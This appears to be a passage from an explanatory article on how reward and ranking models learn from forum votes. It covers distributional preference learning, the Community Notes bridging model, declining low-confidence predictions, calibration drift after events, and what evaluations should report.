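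Developers can make a reward model's preferences easier to inspect by building it from a written list of good and bad behaviours. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that learn from human judgments how much weight to give each behaviour on such a list. In one version, a desirable behaviour can never lower the reward and an undesirable one can never raise it. If the list included citing a reliable source as a desirable behaviour, for example, votes from a forum whose members downvoted unwelcome sources could reduce that behaviour's weight to zero but couldn't make it negative. The list also limits what the model can learn from the votes, so if it has no item for a comment's political side, the model has less opportunity to learn a preference for one side.

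### Local approval for local uses

A forum can reasonably want a model that reflects its members' tastes. People join r/Conservative to talk with other conservatives, and r/AskHistorians would be worse if its ranking followed the tastes of r/2007scape. Goyal and colleagues propose models for individual communities that are small enough to run alongside a site's feed. They also suggest letting readers choose between the models, so someone could apply a science forum's standards to their news feed.

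A community can also decide whose approval counts. *Cura* (2023) is a system that predicts which posts chosen curators would upvote, treating an upvote as a sign that the curator wants to see the post in the community. This avoids treating all voters as one group with the same tastes. A forum that dislikes its ranking can also correct it by choosing different curators, although few people may still see posts by members who disagree with those curators.

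Training a model on one forum's votes is much harder to justify when its answers are meant for people outside the forum. A model trained on r/Conservative's votes is well suited to tell a member which news sources other members like, but if people will ask a general chatbot which sources are accurate, its developer should train and test it on evidence about accuracy. Adding votes from r/askaliberal to those from r/Conservative would not be enough, because a source's popularity with both forums wouldn't show whether it was accurate.

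## Ways to represent disagreement and to decline a prediction

A preference model that returns a single number may give the same score to a comment that divides a forum and one that everyone is indifferent to. Developers have tried to fix this by predicting how widely opinions will vary, or by separating a comment's political appeal from its general appeal. They can also have the model withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong.

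### Predicting a range of opinions

People's disagreement about a text is often more than random error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research on subjective tasks in which the same disagreements reappeared when researchers repeated the measurements. A model can therefore try to predict the disagreement itself.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for this, called distributional preference learning. In one version, the model returns a mean value μ and a standard deviation σ for each text, and calculates

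P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Training needs only pairs with a known winner, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Pairwise comparisons can show how much opinions vary, because a contested comment beats more popular comments more often than a dull one does. Suppose a contested comment and a dull one both have a mean of 0, but the contested comment has a standard deviation of 3 and the dull one 0.5. Each beats the other half the time. The dull comment beats a popular comment with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 only 8% of the time, but the contested comment beats it 37% of the time.

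The same output gives a rough measure of how much the model is missing:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

On Anthropic's data, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 when Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed them. The model had no labels showing that people had judged the pairs by two different standards. A forum with two camps should also have a low r², but careless voting would lower it too, so a low value doesn't prove that a forum has camps.

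Developers can use the distribution to be cautious by ranking answers on a low percentile instead of the mean. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, one of their models ranked the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of the trick prompts, down from 32.1%, and was just as accurate on helpfulness. This works well when one group's objection signals danger, but in a political forum it would push down almost anything that one camp dislikes. The contested comment above would score about −7 and the dull one about −1.2, although their means are equal.

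The standard deviations are also hard to interpret. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the predicted probabilities stay the same, so a standard deviation of 3 has no fixed meaning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two extra labels for each text, which record whether it clears a low and a high bar of quality. If the bars are set at 0 and 1, and 60% of people place a comment above the low bar and 40% above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 2. If the figures are 93% and 7%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 0.34.

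After training on a dataset with split votes, Fang and colleagues' models reached 78% to 82% accuracy on one standard test, compared with 73% for a model without the bars and 72% for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry was slightly ahead on a second test, but fell behind when the team trained on two larger datasets. The labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from information about good answers in these labels rather than from a better way of representing disagreement.

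A normal distribution has only one peak, so it represents a comment that people either love or hate as one that many readers feel lukewarm about. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) can predict a distribution of any shape. It turns random noise into a reward over ten steps, guided by the text. It does this 32 times, and the 32 rewards form the predicted distribution.

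Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 rating points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every answer. For correctness, the baseline was slightly closer on two of three measures.

The model also predicted separate peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings differed by no more than one point. Ratings differed by two points or more on 43% of all answers. Together, these figures imply that people roughly agreed on nearly half of the answers with several predicted peaks. Several predicted peaks are therefore only a weak sign that a text is contested.

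Reddit's public scores are poor training data for any of these methods, which need each person's judgments. A model trained on net scores would detect a split between two camps only if the balance between them changed from thread to thread.

A distribution also leaves out who holds each opinion. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes this objection to distributional preference learning. If half of a forum's voters like comment a and half like comment b, the two distributions look identical whether the same voters like both comments or each half likes a different one.

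### Separating viewpoint from broad appeal

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), keeps track of who agrees with whom. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

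Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, set out the model behind it. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater's intercept, i(rater), measures how generously that person rates. The two factors, f, represent viewpoint. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i(note), is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. Raters don't have to state their politics, because the model estimates the factors from patterns of agreement in their ratings.

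The original rule published a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and marked it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Any note in between needed more ratings.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Of these people, 80 are in camp A, whose factor is +1, and 20 are in camp B, whose factor is −1. The raters are all equally generous, so their intercepts are 0, and μ is 0.2. Everyone in camp A rates the first note helpful, and everyone in camp B rates it unhelpful. Both camps moderately like the second note, giving it an average rating of 0.7.

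| Note | Camp A's rating | Camp B's rating | Plain average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Liked moderately by both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

For the first note, the model gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 for camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B. The first note has the higher average because camp A has more raters, but only the second note's intercept reaches 0.40.

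The real system also shrinks each intercept towards zero, so that a few early ratings aren't enough to publish a note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no sign of helpfulness. With 100 ratings, the second note's intercept falls from 0.50 to 0.46, which is still high enough to pass. With 20 ratings it would fall to 0.35, and the note would need 36 ratings of the same quality to pass.

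*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the switch from majority voting to this model to 28 February 2022. Wojcik and colleagues had compared the two approaches in a survey in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the new kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old rule, which required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful, reduced agreement by 22%. The new model's advantage is probably smaller, because the researchers also used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms. In a later survey, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%.

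The system's main drawback is that most notes never appear. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte also examined 529,847 notes that had met every condition of the main model except the intercept threshold. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many of these will never pass, since 44% of the older ones received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

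Laprevotte proposes to publish a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The rule compares the support and opposition from each side, along with the number of raters. In a replay of 857,256 notes in the order people wrote them, it published about three-quarters of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. It typically published notes only 0.9 hours sooner than X had.

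A single viewpoint factor may also be too few. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding a second factor reduced the typical error on held-out ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, and adding a third barely changed it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the factor wouldn't get more of the divisive notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts stay low, but it would show that one group of raters finds them helpful.

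Researchers can't apply this model to Reddit's public data, because it needs each person's votes on many comments. If the 100 people in the example voted on a Reddit comment, with camp A upvoting and camp B downvoting, the public score would be +60. The score would also be +60 if four in five members of each camp upvoted the comment and the rest downvoted it.

Reddit has the individual votes, so it could fit the model and then train a text model to predict a new comment's intercept and factor before anyone votes. This would suit r/PoliticalDiscussion better than r/Conservative, whose members may not want a ranking that rewards comments for pleasing their opponents. A forum with few opponents would also have too few ratings from the other side to fit the model well. A high intercept is evidence of broad approval, so a false claim that both camps believe could still score well.

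### Answering only the easier pairs

A model can also decline to predict a pair when its confidence is low. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a calibrated model predicts 400 pairs with 90% confidence and 600 with 55%. It is right on 360 of the first group and 330 of the second, for an overall accuracy of 69%. If it answers only the 400 confident pairs, its accuracy rises to 90%. The predictions themselves are the same, and the gain comes entirely from leaving out the harder pairs.

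Wang and colleagues tested this with their diffusion model. They measured confidence by how consistently one answer beat the other across the model's repeated samples. When the model declined the least certain 30% of pairs, its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. Given these figures, it would have been right on about 64% of the pairs it declined, which is well above chance, so declining them discards useful predictions. The gains were smaller on tests of factual and technical correctness, averaging 2.8 points.

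A model that gives 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anything. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to rank. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, and the model with 400 confident pairs scores about 0.18. Goyal and colleagues report 0.21 for their local ModernBERT models and describe their models as reasonably calibrated, but the Brier score alone can't establish that. A clearer check is to group the predictions by confidence and count how many in each group were right.

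### Confidence after events change

Calibration can fail when the votes change. Suppose that in 100 of the 400 confident pairs, one comment praises Senator Hale and the other criticises the senator, and that the model was trained before the recording came out. The model still predicts with 90% confidence that the praise will win, but it now wins only 10% of the time. The model gets 270 of the other 300 confident pairs right and 10 of these 100, so its accuracy on the pairs it answers falls from 90% to 70%. It doesn't decline any more pairs than before, because the text of the comments hasn't changed.

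Recent votes would reveal the problem. The developer could then lower the model's stated confidence from 90% to 70%, which would be right on average but too low for the 300 unaffected pairs and much too high for the 100 about Hale. Only retraining on newer votes can reverse the predictions about Hale. Before retraining, the developer has to wait until enough recent comments have collected most of their votes, which may take months on a small forum.

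Developers can find out how often to retrain by testing each version on the period that follows its training data. For example, they could train on votes up to the end of March and test on April, then add April's votes and test on May. If accuracy drops sharply within a month, a yearly update is not enough. Li and colleagues measured large losses on later comments, which suggests that a test on votes from the training period can be very misleading.

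*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) already tests Community Notes models this way, using ratings up to a given week to predict the next week's, from July 2023 to June 2024. A model that gives raters different weights reduced the average error by 5.7% compared with the standard model. A test that mixed old and new ratings could not have shown whether that improvement would carry over to future ratings.

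### The cost of silence

In a political forum, the pairs a model declines are likely to be those on which the camps disagree, which is more of a problem than declining a random sample. Suppose the camps disagree on 300 of the 1,000 pairs, and the model answers only 15 of those but 385 of the other 700. A developer could truthfully report 90% accuracy on the 40% of pairs answered, even though the model declined 95% of the pairs on which the camps disagree.

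Community Notes also publishes a smaller share of the notes written on contested subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, compared with 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. These rates shouldn't necessarily be equal, because notes on contested subjects may be worse on average. But readers can mistake the lack of a note for a sign that a post is accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem more accurate.

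A website still has to order comments when the model declines to make a prediction. If it ranks them by the votes so far, the first few voters have more influence over the contested comments than over the others. A reward model that declines to compare two answers gives the language model no training signal for that pair, so the language model keeps any political lean it already had. Developers should decide what happens to the declined cases before they choose a confidence threshold.

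The model's confidence doesn't show why a pair is hard to predict. The two comments may be equally good, the voters may be split, or the subject may be new to the model. Newer training data would probably help only when the subject is new.

### Predictions in moderators' hands

The Positive Queue study, *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, shows that moderators can take over where a prediction is doubtful. It gave five moderators a browser tool that helps them find and reward good contributions. The tool predicts whether each post or comment will score in the top quarter or the bottom half for its subreddit. Its models were trained separately for each subreddit, without the posts and comments in the quarter between those two groups.

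| Subreddit | Accuracy, posts | AUROC, posts | Accuracy, comments | AUROC, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 385,000 subscribers | 76.5% | 0.727 | 72.5% | 0.608 |
| Music, 325,000 subscribers | 77.8% | 0.749 | 73.4% | 0.616 |
| Sports, 4 million subscribers | 78.3% | 0.780 | 74.9% | 0.584 |

These accuracies look better than they are. The bottom half contains twice as many comments as the top quarter, so a model that always predicted a low score would be right about 67% of the time. The comment models were only six to eight percentage points more accurate. The larger sports forum has the highest accuracy for comments but the lowest AUROC, so the forums rank differently depending on the measure. None of the three forums is political, so the study can't show whether predictions would be less useful in political forums.

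The moderators used the predictions mostly to narrow down what to read, then judged the posts themselves. Of the 13 posts they picked as worth rewarding, the tool had labelled four "Undesirable" or "Highly undesirable". One moderator was most interested in posts with a high predicted score and little engagement, because these might be good posts that readers had missed. The same moderator thought scores favour quick, easy content over posts that take longer to appreciate.

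The researchers now think that "Undesirable" was a poor label, since the model predicts popularity rather than quality, and suggest wording such as "likely to be well received". The labels also lack an option for "unsure", which matters more in a divided forum. A comment likely to split the forum could get the same label, "Neutral", as one that nobody would care about. With a separate label for doubtful predictions, moderators could see which comments most need their judgment.

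### What an evaluation should report

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a model suits a particular forum. The invented results below are for two forums, using the same model design, and both items in each pair come from the same thread.

| Result | Political forum | Specialist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same period as training | 64% | 68% |
| Estimated accuracy ceiling | 70% | 80% |
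| Share of the possible margin over guessing | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy three months later | 58% | 67% |
| Share of pairs predicted with high confidence | 15% | 30% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 88% | 90% |

The model is less accurate on the political forum but closer to the maximum possible accuracy there. It scores 14 of a possible 20 points above guessing, compared with 18 of a possible 30 on the specialist forum, so a better model could gain more on the specialist forum. The political model needs more frequent retraining. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that the political model was simply worse.

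Researchers should report these figures by community as well as by topic, because forums on the same topic can differ more than the topics do. They should also report the number of votes, or at least separate accuracy figures for pairs with few votes and pairs with many. Without access to Reddit's vote counts, outside researchers would have to use score size as a rough substitute, which works poorly for contested comments.

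Models that predict disagreement need two further checks, described in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025). The first is whether predicted disagreement rises and falls with actual disagreement. The second is how close the predicted share of people on each side is to the actual share. If 20% of voters like a comment and the model predicts 80%, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority wrong.
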